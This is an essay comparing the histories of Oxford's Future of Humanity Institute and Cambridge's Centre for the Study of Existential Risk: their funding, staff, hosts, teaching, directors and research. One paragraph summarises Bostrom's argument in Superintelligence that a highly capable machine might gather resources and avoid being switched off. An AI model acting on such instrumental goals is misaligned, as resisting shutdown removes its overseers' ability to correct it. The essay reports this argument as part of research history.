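Cambridge launched the Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH) on 21 November 2023, around the time FHI's remaining staff learned they would lose their jobs. The university's announcement, *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, included praise for the institute from the vice-chancellor, Deborah Prentice, and mentioned plans for more master's and doctoral programmes.

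For most of the previous decade the two centres had been more alike than this suggests. Both relied on external funding and hired most of their researchers for a few years at a time, and neither ran a taught degree. Some of CSER's current ties to Cambridge are too new to have helped it through its difficult years.

### Had FHI outgrown its faculty?

FHI had not outgrown the faculty that housed it, according to the faculty's own figures, although Ough writes that it had. Outgrowing its host therefore can't explain FHI's trouble at Oxford.

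The best count comes from the University of Oxford's *Unit-level environment template (REF5b)*, which the philosophers wrote for the Research Excellence Framework (REF), Britain's national assessment of university research. FHI had 34 staff, while the faculty had a core of 55 professors and associate professors, and more than 150 philosophers in all. The document mentions an institute that opened in September 2020, so the count probably dates from around the start of the freeze, when FHI may already have been slightly below its peak of about 40. Even at that peak, FHI was smaller than the faculty's core.

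The claim has some basis, though. The faculty's three older research centres had 67 staff between them, half of them at FHI, compared with 55 professors, so a professor would have had some reason to feel that temporary researchers were taking over the faculty.

FHI brought in £8.2 million, or 30%, of the faculty's £27.0 million research income over the seven years to 2020, according to REF 2021's *Environment submissions database*. Its neighbour, the Uehiro Centre, brought in £7.7 million. FHI's 2018 grant from Open Philanthropy was nominally worth £4.4 million a year, while the whole faculty's research income had averaged £4.3 million a year since 2015. If FHI had spent the grant on schedule, it could have brought in more research money than the rest of the faculty combined.

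FHI's staff was also unusual. Ough reports that it included many more non-philosophers than philosophers. A machine learning researcher could not easily give tutorials on Aristotle or take over a retiring philosopher's job. FHI's staff therefore had few ways to move into the rest of the faculty, and I suspect this mattered more than the headcount.

CSER also makes up a large share of its host. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* page lists 53 people across ITH's three centres and its office, so CSER accounts for about a quarter of the institute if it still has about fourteen staff. But ITH consists of those centres and their support staff, and has no older group of professors with their own subject for CSER to outgrow.

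### Temporary jobs on both sides

FHI's short contracts led to high turnover. If the institute hired ten people in the same year on three-year contracts, and about 30% stayed on after each contract, in line with Sandberg's guess, three would still be there in the fourth year and one in the seventh. Some people did stay much longer, including Sandberg and Toby Ord, but most left before they could have made many friends in the faculty.

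Much of the growth after 2018 was in junior posts. According to the University of Oxford, the Research Scholars Programme took eight to ten people a year for two years each. If every place was filled, the programme had 16 to 20 scholars at a time, equivalent to up to half the institute's peak staff.

The usual alternative at Oxford is an established post, a permanent job that the university normally fills again when the holder leaves. A typical notice, the University of Oxford's *Associate Professorship or Professorship of Philosophy* (2025), advertises a permanent job shared with Merton College. Bostrom complained to Ough that the faculty thought in terms of hiring someone to teach ancient philosophy and replacing them with another ancient philosopher when they retired 40 years later, while he wanted to be able to change direction.

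Bostrom's description is a bit unfair. Since 2014 the faculty had chosen to build up feminist philosophy, hiring five people to permanent posts. It had also given its new Institute for Ethics in AI two permanent associate professorships, one of them shared with the computer science department, and appointed a senior computer scientist there. This makes it harder to accept Sandberg's suggestion that Oxford's rules alone stopped FHI from making senior appointments outside philosophy. The faculty could hire across disciplines, but it may not have wanted to do so for FHI, or FHI may not have made a case that the faculty found persuasive.

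Sandberg also argues that the hiring rules favoured people with conventional careers, such as postdoctoral researchers from elite universities. He thinks this worked against minorities and in practice blocked some appointments from under-represented groups. Other rules were ordinary for a large employer. Every selection committee needed at least one man, at least one woman and a chair trained in recruitment, and new staff had to fit Oxford's pay scales. An institute that hired once every few years would hardly have noticed these rules, but FHI was hiring all the time.

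CSER's jobs in its first decade looked much the same. According to the University of Cambridge's research assessment document, its staff were mostly research associates, the usual title for postdoctoral researchers. One of them, the philosopher Adrian Currie, left on 31 August 2018, a month before the centre's first Templeton grant ended. The centre then recruited three people specifically for its second Templeton project. Its notice *Research Associate/Senior Research Associate In Communication and Outreach* advertised one of these jobs with funding until 30 November 2022, the month that grant ended.

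Both centres had early staff who stayed for a long time. At CSER, Shahar Avin arrived in September 2015, and the Institute for Technology and Humanity still lists him in 2026, now as an assistant research professor. Before 2023, CSER's staff had no obvious advantage over FHI's in job security, and in 2018 their jobs were probably less secure.

### Two different kinds of host

CSER had a different kind of host from FHI from the beginning, since CRASSH was not tied to a single discipline. CRASSH also housed some of CSER's administration. Its page *Haydn Belfield* lists Belfield as CSER's academic project administrator from January 2017 to June 2018.

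CSER's host, CRASSH, also benefited from the arrangement. It had worked with CSER's staff on the successful Leverhulme bid, according to CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015). The bid was worth £10 million over ten years. This was a clear success for a unit whose purpose is to start collaborations between disciplines. Oxford's philosophers had less to gain when FHI won money for biosecurity, because few of them worked on it.

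Oxford, like Cambridge, could provide a host without a single discipline to protect. The Oxford Research Centre in the Humanities (TORCH), a unit a little like CRASSH, opened in 2012 and employed some research staff directly. But by then FHI was seven years old and settled in the philosophy faculty, and a humanities centre would not have been a natural home for computer scientists.

When CSER moved from CRASSH to ITH, it stayed within the School of Arts and Humanities, to which both hosts belong, according to the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor* (2024) job particulars. The School had received the Isaac Newton Trust's grant for CSER, and its officials already knew the centre.

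ITH also sits directly under the School, at the same level as Cambridge's Faculty of Philosophy. Its manager reports to the School's deputy secretary and runs an office that handles recruitment, budgets and grants for all three centres, according to the University of Cambridge's *Institute Manager* (2026) notice. The institute spends about £6 million a year. The School put its total budget at over £45 million in 2024, so ITH may account for about an eighth of it, though the figures are from different years and may not count the same things.

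The main evidence that CRASSH was a good host is the lack of any public quarrel, so its role in CSER's survival is easy to overstate. ITH is an even weaker explanation, because Cambridge had already kept CSER for eleven years when it created the institute. The university presumably included the centre because it thought well of it, so joining ITH is better evidence of CSER's standing in 2023 than of how the centre earned it.

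### FHI moves in with the charities

FHI moved further from the faculty in 2021, when it left Littlegate House for Trajan House, a converted school building on Mill Street. Littlegate House had been full since at least October 2019, and the faculty's policy was to find more space before it let research centres grow. FHI shared Trajan House with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes the movement, and several similar organisations.

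The building suited FHI's research. Sandberg writes that one aim was to get people from the different organisations to mix and talk to each other. But university rules still applied to FHI's staff, and barred them from the nap room. The institute had also moved away from the Uehiro Centre, its closest ally in the faculty and its neighbour for some fifteen years. It was now a guest of the effective altruism movement, which the university did not much care for, according to a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism whom Ough interviewed.

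Meanwhile the faculty was planning to move to the Schwarzman Centre, a new building that would bring most of Oxford's humanities departments together. Some of the faculty's research centres would move too, and the university promised the Institute for Ethics in AI a "very prominent footprint" there. The faculty is now based in the building.

The freeze began the year before FHI moved to Trajan House, so the move did not cause it. Another part of the faculty also had offices there: the Global Priorities Institute, a newer centre that studies how to do the most good with limited resources. But the move made it easier to see FHI as an effective altruist organisation connected to Oxford mainly by its payroll.

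CSER's office history was less eventful. *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, which Avin, Sundaram and colleagues submitted to Parliament before ITH's launch, gave the centre's address as 16 Mill Lane, Cambridge. ITH now has the same address, so CSER's neighbours are other university researchers.

### What does teaching do for a centre?

Oxford admits more than 500 undergraduates a year to study philosophy, always jointly with another subject, according to the Faculty of Philosophy's *About the Faculty*. FHI's staff had no duty to teach any of them. Bostrom told Ough that he wanted to let brilliant people work with as few distractions as possible, and this may well have been the right decision for the research. This arrangement also meant that the faculty could lose FHI without having to cancel any lectures.

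One way a taught course can protect a centre is by providing regular income. A master's course with 20 students paying £20,000 each, for example, would bring in £400,000 a year. If the university kept half for its own costs, the other £200,000 would be enough to pay three staff £60,000 each. As long as students kept applying, the centre would receive this income every year without having to persuade a foundation.

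Teaching is also the usual reason universities create permanent jobs. A permanent lecturer is still there when a grant runs out and can apply for the next one. Funders often want the person leading a project to have a contract at least as long as the project, which is a problem for a centre where everyone's job ends in two years.

Permanent academics also have more say in what their university does. In Oxford's philosophy faculty, the professors and associate professors set the direction of research, and the Faculty Board decides on priorities and appointments. Early-career researchers had a representative on the board's research committee, but that gave an institute with 34 staff little say.

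Finally, teaching students makes a centre part of the university's plans. Once a university has offered places for October, it has to provide the teaching. It can still close the course, but it has to stop admissions first and see the existing students through to their degrees, which gives the centre's supporters time to object.

FHI did not pay for teaching, but it awarded 16 doctoral scholarships in two years. The faculty, which was finding graduate funding harder to get, listed them among its successes. But the scholarships went to people in subjects including law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology, so much of the benefit went to other departments.

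The faculty would probably have considered a degree connected with one of its research centres. Staff at the Uehiro Centre already ran a master's course in practical ethics, mostly for part-time students such as doctors and lawyers. A course on the future of humanity might have attracted plenty of applicants after *Superintelligence*, but it would have taken time from people who had come to FHI because they didn't have to teach.

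### Cambridge's new degree

CSER took its first master's students in autumn 2025, for an MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience. Cambridge describes the degree as the world's first full-time postgraduate course in existential risk studies. According to the university, the one-year course includes at least 48 hours of seminars and ten hours of individual supervision. Students write essays in the first two terms and then a dissertation. They can then apply for a PhD in a relevant faculty, and CSER has its own doctoral programme.

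To start the course, Cambridge advertised in 2024 for two assistant professors who would design the curriculum and do most of the teaching. They would also have to publish research, help run CSER and apply for grants. Depending on their subject, they might also report to another faculty or department, which would give CSER a link to that part of the university. Cambridge later advertised another assistant professorship and fixed-term jobs for teaching associates.

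None of these assistant professorships is permanent, although the job title suggests otherwise. The advertisement for the first two, the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk) x 2*, offered funding for four years "in the first instance". The next one, the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience*, offered three years. Neither advertisement names the funder. The money could come from course fees, School funds or a donor, and the fixed terms suggest that Cambridge has not yet promised to keep the posts in its regular budget.

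The table shows the length and funding of some recent jobs at CSER and its host.

| Job | How long it lasts | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Two assistant professors, advertised in 2024 | Four years in the first instance | Not named |
| Another assistant professor, starting by September 2026 | Three years in the first instance | Not named |
| Environmental researcher | Until 30 September 2028 | Grantham Foundation |
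| Evidence Exchange researcher | Until 31 July 2029 | UKRI |
| Part-time research assistant to the director, advertised in 2025 | Twelve months in the first instance | Not named |
| Rees Feinberg Professor | Indefinitely, from an endowment | Carl Feinberg's gift |
| ITH's manager, advertised in 2026 | Permanent | Not named |

The endowed professorship is the only academic post here with lasting funding. The manager's job is permanent, but it belongs to ITH and would presumably continue if CSER closed.

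The degree also came too late to explain why CSER survived. The centre had no master's students when its first grants ran out in 2018 or when the second Templeton grant ended in 2022, and it survived both times. The new course may protect it from now on. Within months of the first students' arrival, Cambridge described the degree as "popular", though this was in an advertisement for a teaching post on the course.

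CSER may find out fairly soon how much protection it has. Five jobs there will end within about a year of each other, and the centre may have only fourteen full-time staff. Cambridge hired the first two assistant professors between November 2024 and September 2025, so their four-year terms will end between late 2028 and September 2029. The later assistant professorship and the two research jobs with fixed end dates will finish in the same period.

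## Who led each centre, and who could overrule the leader?

CSER's director is largely responsible for finding the money to replace the centre's expiring jobs. The duties in CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* (2022) notice include research, fundraising, administration and leading the centre's efforts "to secure longevity for the Centre within the University".

Nick Bostrom was FHI's only director in its nineteen years. Ough writes that, by all accounts, Bostrom spent little time on relations with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy.

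### What Bostrom protected

Bostrom wanted his staff to have time to think and the freedom to choose what to think about. He told Ough that they were like jewels that needed a setting made for them. They didn't have to teach, and they faced less and less pressure to publish in the usual academic ways. According to Sandberg, as FHI grew, they could start their own groups and run them with wide autonomy. The institute held very few planning meetings, and most of its meetings were for discussing ideas.

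Bostrom guarded his own time carefully. He usually arrived in the afternoon and worked into the small hours, and staff tended to catch him in the kitchen while he made a vegetable smoothie. Tanya Singh, who spent five years at FHI in senior operations jobs, partly as his executive assistant, told Ough that she knocked on his door only seven or eight times. Bostrom also kept a running score for the institute on a whiteboard, which he usually updated at night. He told Ough that his method of calculating it was "shrouded in mystery". He was partly joking, but colleagues complained seriously that he didn't tell them enough.

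Much of this freedom depended on the administrators working very long hours. Singh sometimes worked 22 hours a day. In a tribute that Sandberg prints, Bostrom calls the administrators' efforts "heroic" and recalls a Yale law graduate who volunteered for the lowest-level office tasks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, their predecessor, wrote after the closure that FHI praised people for working absurdly long hours when it should have fixed the problems that made those hours necessary. When Singh left in June 2022, the faculty provided a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours.

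Sandberg accepts part of the criticism, writing that FHI gave little weight to structure and hierarchy and that this "sometimes backfired". An institute of forty needs more delegation than an informal group of four, because others must be able to make decisions when the director is busy. Sandberg thinks FHI "somewhat failed" to delegate more as it grew.

### A monthly meeting with the faculty

By Ó hÉigeartaigh's account, it once took little effort to improve relations with the faculty. When he joined FHI in 2011, his colleagues regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who blocked everything they wanted to do. Ó hÉigeartaigh got to know him and started meeting him monthly to go through FHI's plans. FHI could do nearly everything it wanted, though it sometimes had to follow a procedure it had been ignoring or tell somebody who needed to know. Ignoring the procedures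 had made a lot of extra work for the administrator. The administrator later worked overtime to help FHI meet deadlines, and once came in on Easter Monday to sort out a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

Ó hÉigeartaigh blames Bostrom for much of the friction. He says Bostrom was stubborn about a huge range of things, "from expensive cups to fonts", and treated too many of them as battles to win against the university. Sandberg gives a harmless example of this stubbornness. He and Bostrom argued for years about exactly how concave the sides of the diamond in FHI's logo should be. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks an institute with strange ideas should try to be easy to deal with otherwise, so that it has some goodwill left when its intellectual independence is at stake.

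He worked at FHI for only four years and left long before the freeze, so he can't say from daily experience what 2020 was like. He suspects both sides were by then too irritated for a monthly meeting to have helped. Another former colleague, who spent three and a half years at FHI and also had to manage relations with the faculty, respects his view but divides the blame differently. Still, his account makes it hard to believe the two organisations were incompatible from the start.

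### The Cotton-Barratt letter

In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, the mathematician who had led the Research Scholars Programme, resigned from FHI. He addressed his resignation letter to Bostrom but also shared it with FHI's staff and some of the institute's allies. He later showed it to Ough, who describes it as gentle in tone and serious in substance.

Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership and criticised his management. He wrote that Bostrom was bad at delegating and reluctant to put effort into communicating with staff. He also wrote that Bostrom put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university, and that the institute had suffered as a result.

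The letter eventually reached the Faculty of Philosophy, which dismayed FHI's staff. Ough reports that Cotton-Barratt did not pass it on, but does not say who did. Bostrom told Ough that the letter was well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm". He attributed it to effective altruism's culture of extreme openness and said that it had set FHI back administratively by about a year. Cotton-Barratt told Ough in 2024 that he had written the letter in the hope of improving the institute, and that Bostrom had done "a great job building FHI".

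The freeze was already in place when the letter was sent, so the letter can't have caused it. But it may have made the freeze harder to lift, because in it a senior insider told the faculty that FHI had a management problem. Bostrom's estimate of the damage also supports one of Cotton-Barratt's points. If a single letter could set FHI back a year, the faculty's opinion of the institute mattered a great deal, and maintaining it was worth some of the director's time.

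The letter is valuable evidence because Cotton-Barratt wrote it more than two years before FHI closed, when he still hoped to change the institute. Sandberg and Ó hÉigeartaigh made their criticisms after the closure, when people were looking for explanations.

### Who could overrule Bostrom?

Ough's history of FHI mentions no board that could have told Bostrom to delegate more or to spend more time with the faculty. His colleagues could try to persuade him, and leave if that failed, but they admired him greatly. One told Ough that you had to see Bostrom in discussion to realise how much cleverer he was than the other researchers.

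The Faculty of Philosophy could overrule Bostrom because it controlled FHI's contracts and money. But it had only blunt ways of doing so, such as a hiring freeze, which could stop him from expanding the institute but couldn't make him better at running it.

FHI's senior staff discussed dividing Bostrom's job so that he would stay in charge of research and a chief executive would take over management. This was one of several rescue plans from the institute's last years, none of which was carried out. The idea of sharing the work was not new, since FHI had an assistant director, Niel Bowerman, from 2015 to 2017.

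### A director with less power

Ó hÉigeartaigh went to CSER reluctantly, with Bostrom's encouragement. His main point in comparing the two jobs is that Bostrom had far more power. At Cambridge, Ó hÉigeartaigh was "nowhere near being a professor", and CSER already had a board of professors, most of whom did not work on existential risk and saw things quite differently from him. The founder whose views were closest to his took a hands-off role. He describes his work at CSER as "executing a shared vision in which my influence was one of many".

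By 2015, the year CSER's first researchers arrived, Ó hÉigeartaigh could see how much this might limit him. He talked to Bostrom, FHI's director, about resigning as CSER's executive director, and Bostrom persuaded him to stay. Ó hÉigeartaigh now thinks that if he had wanted to carry out his own vision, he should have continued his research, become a professor and then started something smaller.

CSER had to report regularly to its Management Board. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Six Month Report*, the public version of its spring 2019 report to the board, covers the five months since the previous report and describes the centre's policy work, new staff, workshops and publications. Partha Dasgupta chaired the board, and the government had just asked him to lead a review of the economics of biodiversity.

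CSER's board received a report twice a year, and its members knew what the centre was doing. A director who was neglecting the university would have had to explain this to senior academics. The board couldn't run the centre on two reports a year, and Ó hÉigeartaigh does not give an example of it vetoing a decision. FHI had no obvious equivalent to this board.

### What did Rees and Price bring?

According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, its founders set out "to steer a small fraction of Cambridge's great intellectual resources", and some of its reputation, towards humanity's survival. Rees was the Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, and Price held a senior chair.

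The two Templeton grants show one benefit, since Price and Rees led the projects. CSER's *Research Assistant* notice, for a job funded until November 2022, names Rees as director of the second, so he was still lending his name to the centre's fundraising a decade after helping to found it. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was himself externally funded, would have been a weaker candidate to lead a large grant.

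The rest is inference. Heads of departments probably answered Rees's and Price's emails, and any official considering closing CSER would have expected an awkward conversation with both men. Neither man's career depended on the centre, so both could have complained freely. But nobody has described either of them stepping in to save CSER, and the centre may never have needed the threat of a complaint.

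Bostrom was also a professor, and he became internationally famous after *Superintelligence*. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised the book but had no say over jobs in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Rees and Price's standing was more useful because it was within the university that employed CSER's staff.

### CSER's succession of directors

Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh shared the leadership at first. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's page *Managing Extreme Technological Risk with the University of Cambridge (video)* (2021) lists Price as academic director, Ó hÉigeartaigh as executive director and Catherine Rhodes as academic project manager. These titles must predate the page, because Rhodes had already replaced Ó hÉigeartaigh as executive director. The two announced the change in an undated letter that covers the centre's plans for 2019 to 2024. Ó hÉigeartaigh became co-director and took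 charge of a programme on artificial intelligence.

In 2021 CSER created the kind of management job that FHI had discussed but never created. According to CSER's notice *Deputy Director (Fixed Term, 3 years)* (2021), the deputy would take over the day-to-day running of the centre, including its staff and finances. CSER had about 30 staff by then, close to FHI's size a year earlier.

The director's job advertised in 2022 replaced the executive director's and came with funding for five years. Ó hÉigeartaigh returned as interim director during the search, according to the announcement *New CSER Director*. In May 2023, CSER named Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia University in New York, as director (CSER, 2023). He took over that July, having already co-directed a social science research centre at Columbia for seven years.

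Connelly did not stay for five years. Sixteen months after he started, the University of Cambridge's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024) notice advertised his job again, this time for an initial one-year term. The job was open to people who wanted to work part-time or on secondment from another job in the university. The notice gives no reason for the change, but it shows that the director now sits on ITH's Executive Management Board, and so meets the other centres' leaders.

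S. M. Amadae, a political scientist who works on nuclear war, became director in March 2025. She was already a CSER research affiliate and had written a paper with Shahar Avin, one of the centre's longest-serving researchers. According to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae* profile, she has a tenured job at the University of Helsinki. A May 2026 news item on the University of Cambridge's *Articles about 'S.M Amadae'* page still calls her the "new Director", fourteen months after she started. Cambridge must therefore have extended the one-year term it advertised or offered her a longer one.

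| Person | Post at CSER | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Huw Price | Academic director | Early years, alongside Ó hÉigeartaigh |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Executive director | From the founding until about 2019 |
| Catherine Rhodes | Executive director | From about 2019 until 2023 at the latest |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Interim director | Until July 2023 |
| Matthew Connelly | Director | July 2023 until about the start of 2025 |
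| S. M. Amadae | Director | Since March 2025 |

The founders stayed involved through most of these changes. Rees publicly welcomed Connelly's appointment, and he and Tallinn were on the fifteen-member advisory board that CSER listed in January 2025.

### Did sharing control help CSER?

Both centres spent part of 2023 without a permanent director. At Cambridge, Ó hÉigeartaigh filled in until Connelly arrived. At Oxford, the university had suspended Bostrom over a racist email from 1996 and barred him from contacting his colleagues. FHI's staff wanted to know where they stood, but Ough was told that the university refused to speak to them because FHI's future was a matter for its director.

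This was partly Oxford's fault. A university that suspends a director can appoint an acting one, and Ough does not mention Oxford doing so. The suspension also came more than two years after the freeze began, so FHI's dependence on Bostrom can't explain how the trouble started, though it helps to explain why nobody managed to end it. The university would discuss FHI's future only with Bostrom, and for months he wasn't allowed to discuss it with anyone at FHI.

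Some of CSER's frequent changes of director were probably a sign of difficulty rather than health. It advertised a five-year directorship and then, two years later, a one-year directorship. New directors also need time to learn how a university works, and they bring their own interests. CSER got through these changes partly because it had a deputy director, long-serving researchers and founders who still took an interest.

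Some people think CSER gave up too much for its stability. Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, argued after FHI closed that Bostrom had kept his institute independent for longer than anyone else in a similar position, and that even closing was better than doing what CSER had done. After talking to other former FHI staff, he became more sympathetic to the view that FHI's impracticality had harmed both the institute and the university.

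Ó hÉigeartaigh rejects the claim that CSER has been bad for the world, but agrees that it is quite different from the centre he would have built. He thinks it is better in some ways and worse in others, and says his professional position limits what he can say about it. He also writes that Bostrom, despite opposition, made some correct decisions that Ó hÉigeartaigh would not have had the courage to make.

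Shared control probably weakened CSER's sense of purpose, since its three founders had each wanted a different kind of centre and its executive director wanted a fourth. It also let the centre lose a director without losing its connections in Cambridge. But FHI could pursue Bostrom's ideas and still keep good relations with its host. Ó hÉigeartaigh held monthly meetings with the faculty's administrator, and these did not require Bostrom to attend or to change his research.

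## What did each centre study, and did breadth protect Cambridge's?

The breadth of CSER's research probably does not explain its survival, because FHI studied at least as many subjects and the two centres shared several of them. Research on climate change, disease and volcanoes can help a centre make friends in many departments, and an institute focused on superintelligent machines might make few, but FHI's research was not limited to that subject.

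### How broad was FHI?

After its early work on human enhancement, FHI moved into AI safety, AI governance and engineered diseases. Its researchers also studied whole brain emulation (copying the structure of a brain into software) and asked whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration. Others calculated how far a spacefaring civilisation could spread. Sandberg and colleagues at the Uehiro Centre wrote about drugs that might strengthen a marriage or help someone get over a break-up.

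Some of this variety was involuntary. Sandberg quotes someone at FHI who complained that the institute had to "chase academic funding pots" and so did work it thought less important. The same person worried that private donors would hold this work against the institute.

The subjects FHI chose for itself were often hard to place in any department. One was anthropics, the study of how our existence can bias what we observe. Suppose a cosmic disaster has a 50% chance of destroying any given region of space every billion years. Of 1,000 regions, about 60 would be left after four billion years. Astronomers in those 60 would find no such disaster in their past and might wrongly conclude that the danger was small. In a 2005 paper in Nature, Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark avoided this bias by considering when Earth formed. If these disasters were common, most observers would live on planets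 that formed early, before the destruction had spread. Earth formed fairly late, so the disasters are probably rare.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg studied a related puzzle about very small risks. Suppose physicists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance that a particle accelerator will destroy the planet, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their argument contains a mistake. If the chance of disaster given a mistake were one in ten thousand, the possibility of a mistake would add a risk of one in ten million (1/1,000 × 1/10,000). That is a hundred times the physicists' figure, so the reliability of their argument matters more than the number it produces.

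FHI also did conventional public health research. During the COVID-19 pandemic, its staff helped estimate how well different government measures worked, and the results appeared in Science. Its biosecurity researchers took part in meetings of the UN's Biological Weapons Convention.

### How did CSER organise its research?

CSER arranged its research mostly by hazard. It worked on biological risks, environmental risks and AI, with a more general strand on managing extreme risks from technology. According to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Our Research* page, CSER is also developing a "methodological toolkit" for identifying and evaluating future risks. Part of its AI work belongs to AI: Futures and Responsibility, a programme it shares with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the separate Cambridge centre that Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to win.

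Some of CSER's work is unusual too. In *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk* (2023), Beard, Cooke and colleagues had participants write stories about how their own field might develop, to get researchers to think about what they were trying to achieve and how they could tell whether they were making progress. In 2025 Luke Kemp, who is affiliated with CSER, published *Goliath's Curse*, a popular history of how societies collapse. CSER's part in Evidence Exchange, which began in 2026 and links civil servants with academics, is not about a particular hazard.

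### Two books and two papers

The two centres differed more in how they worked and whom they wrote for than in how many subjects they covered. FHI's two best-known books and two of CSER's papers illustrate this.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* began in 2009 as a chapter of a book on existential risk and grew into a book of its own, which Oxford University Press published in 2014. Bostrom argues that intelligence and goals are largely independent, so a very intelligent machine could have almost any aim. He adds that many different aims would give a machine the same intermediate goals, such as gathering resources and avoiding being switched off. A machine far more capable than people could therefore be dangerous even if it had no hostility towards them. Bostrom reached these conclusions mostly by reasoning about machines that did not yet exist.

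Ord's *The Precipice*, which Bloomsbury published in 2020, covers existential risks of every kind for general readers. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. He gave one in ten for AI, one in thirty for engineered pandemics and one in a thousand for climate change. These figures are his considered judgements, since there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a rate. According to Sandberg, the British prime minister quoted the book in a speech to the UN General Assembly.

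Two years later Kemp and ten co-authors, including several prominent climate scientists, published *Climate Endgame* in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. They argued that researchers had paid too little attention to warming of 3°C or more, given how likely it was. They proposed a research programme on how such warming could cause mass deaths or societal collapse through famine, extreme weather, conflict and disease. They did not estimate the probability of extinction.

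CSER's work on volcanoes is similar. People who study global volcanic risk had concentrated on the very largest eruptions. In 2021 CSER's Lara Mani and Asaf Tzachor, with the volcanologist Paul Cole, pointed out in Nature Communications that a moderate eruption could do worldwide damage if it happened near a bottleneck in trade or communications, such as the Strait of Malacca or Taiwan's chip factories. They identified seven places where this could happen.

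A volcanologist can check, cite and dispute the volcano paper without accepting any view about the value of the far future, and a climate scientist can do the same with *Climate Endgame*. Ord asked instead whether climate change could destroy humanity's potential for good, and his answer of one in a thousand means little to a reader who isn't interested in that question. CSER's broader remit, which includes collapses that humanity might recover from, made it easier for other academics to see how its work related to theirs.

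This contrast has plenty of exceptions. FHI published many journal papers, and *Goliath's Curse* is a book for the general public. The centres also worked together. A 2017 FHI workshop on how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI led to a well-known report the next year, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Miles Brundage of FHI was its first author and Shahar Avin of CSER its second, and the other authors included people from AI companies and policy organisations. The report covered threats such as automated hacking, drone attacks and targeted propaganda, and recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers. Avin also led a session at FHI in 2019 that produced *Intelligence Rising*, a game for exploring how AI might develop. In 2021, Ord and CSER's Haydn Belfield helped write *Future Proof*, a report on how Britain could prepare for extreme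 risks.

### Did familiar subjects bring CSER help?

A researcher who studies crop failures can find allies, funding and supervisors for students more easily than one who studies the fate of distant galaxies. If a CSER researcher works on crop failures with a plant scientist from another department, the plant scientist gets a publication and perhaps a share of a grant, and has a reason to object if the university threatens to close the centre. A climate charity already has a budget for the subject and experts who can judge an application. A student who wants to write a thesis on it can find a second supervisor.

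The best evidence that breadth protected CSER is its funding for environmental research. The Grantham Foundation for the Protection of the Environment, which has supported CSER more than once, would have been much less likely to pay for work on superintelligence. CSER's interest in policy has also brought in a little money through Evidence Exchange, but that project and the master's students both came long after CSER's early difficulties.

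Familiar subjects don't explain CSER's larger grants as well. The Templeton foundation paid for projects on extreme technological risk and on global risk as a whole. The Leverhulme Trust's £10 million, which greatly raised CSER's standing in Cambridge, was for a new centre on AI, the subject for which FHI was best known. According to the Future of Life Institute, the trust had asked for "bold, disruptive thinking". Ó hÉigeartaigh said the new centre would build on CSER's work on the risks of high-level AI. When CSER announced the award in 2015, it also mentioned another AI research centre, which Bostrom and Ó hÉigeartaigh were leading jointly across the two universities.

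FHI also had familiar subjects and respectable funders, such as the European Union and Amlin, and it had doctoral scholars in departments as far from philosophy as zoology. These connections did not save it, probably because the Faculty of Philosophy controlled its contracts. Many of the people who shared FHI's interests worked elsewhere and could not lift the faculty's hiring freeze.

Familiar subjects may therefore have helped CSER raise money and find collaborators, but the evidence that they saved it is weak. Nobody has described a climate science or public health department defending CSER to the university.

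### Did CSER sacrifice quality for acceptance?

Oliver Habryka's complaint that CSER gave way to the academic pressures FHI resisted predates FHI's closure by several years. In 2019 he was a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and he recommended $75,080 for Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at the Leverhulme Centre. Because the money would go through that centre, he also reviewed an article that its director, Stephen Cave, wrote with CSER's Ó hÉigeartaigh. His review appears in the fund's *August 2019* (2019) grant report.

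Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had argued that researchers were wrong to split into two camps, one worried about AI's present harms and the other about its long-term dangers. They gave three reasons for the camps to work together: design choices made today may be hard to reverse, governments can prepare now for changes such as job losses, and today's rules and institutions will shape how people deal with more powerful systems.

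Habryka had several objections:

- Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh counted large-scale unemployment as a long-term concern alongside machines escaping human control. Habryka thought the stakes were too different for this to make sense, and noted that all their concrete examples were of the less serious kind.
- They suggested that a legal requirement for AI systems to be explainable would bring more money into transparent systems. Habryka replied that nobody knew how to define an explainable system well enough to regulate it, so that a law would be either useless or harmful.
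- By connecting extinction risk to arguments about jobs, they might draw it into political disputes in which people had already taken sides.

The first objection is a good one, because mass unemployment would be terrible but not an existential risk by either centre's definition. It does less to weaken the article's main argument, since rules made today can affect later AI even if present and future problems differ enormously in scale. The objection about politics depends on a guess about how people would react. Working with those who already care about AI's present harms might also win allies.

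Habryka then claimed more broadly that the article's faults were typical of both Cambridge centres and that their work on AI policy might do more harm than good. He admitted that his review did not provide enough evidence for this. A short article written to make peace between two groups is also a poor sample of the work of a centre that publishes on volcanoes and bioengineering. He praised the centres for letting researchers explore many topics with "relatively little institutional oversight", which is hard to reconcile with his later view that CSER had surrendered to its university. He was enthusiastic about Avin's work in particular. Two years later the same fund paid $6,917 for a research assistant to help Avin and Whittlestone with a CSER project on the lessons of COVID-19, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report.

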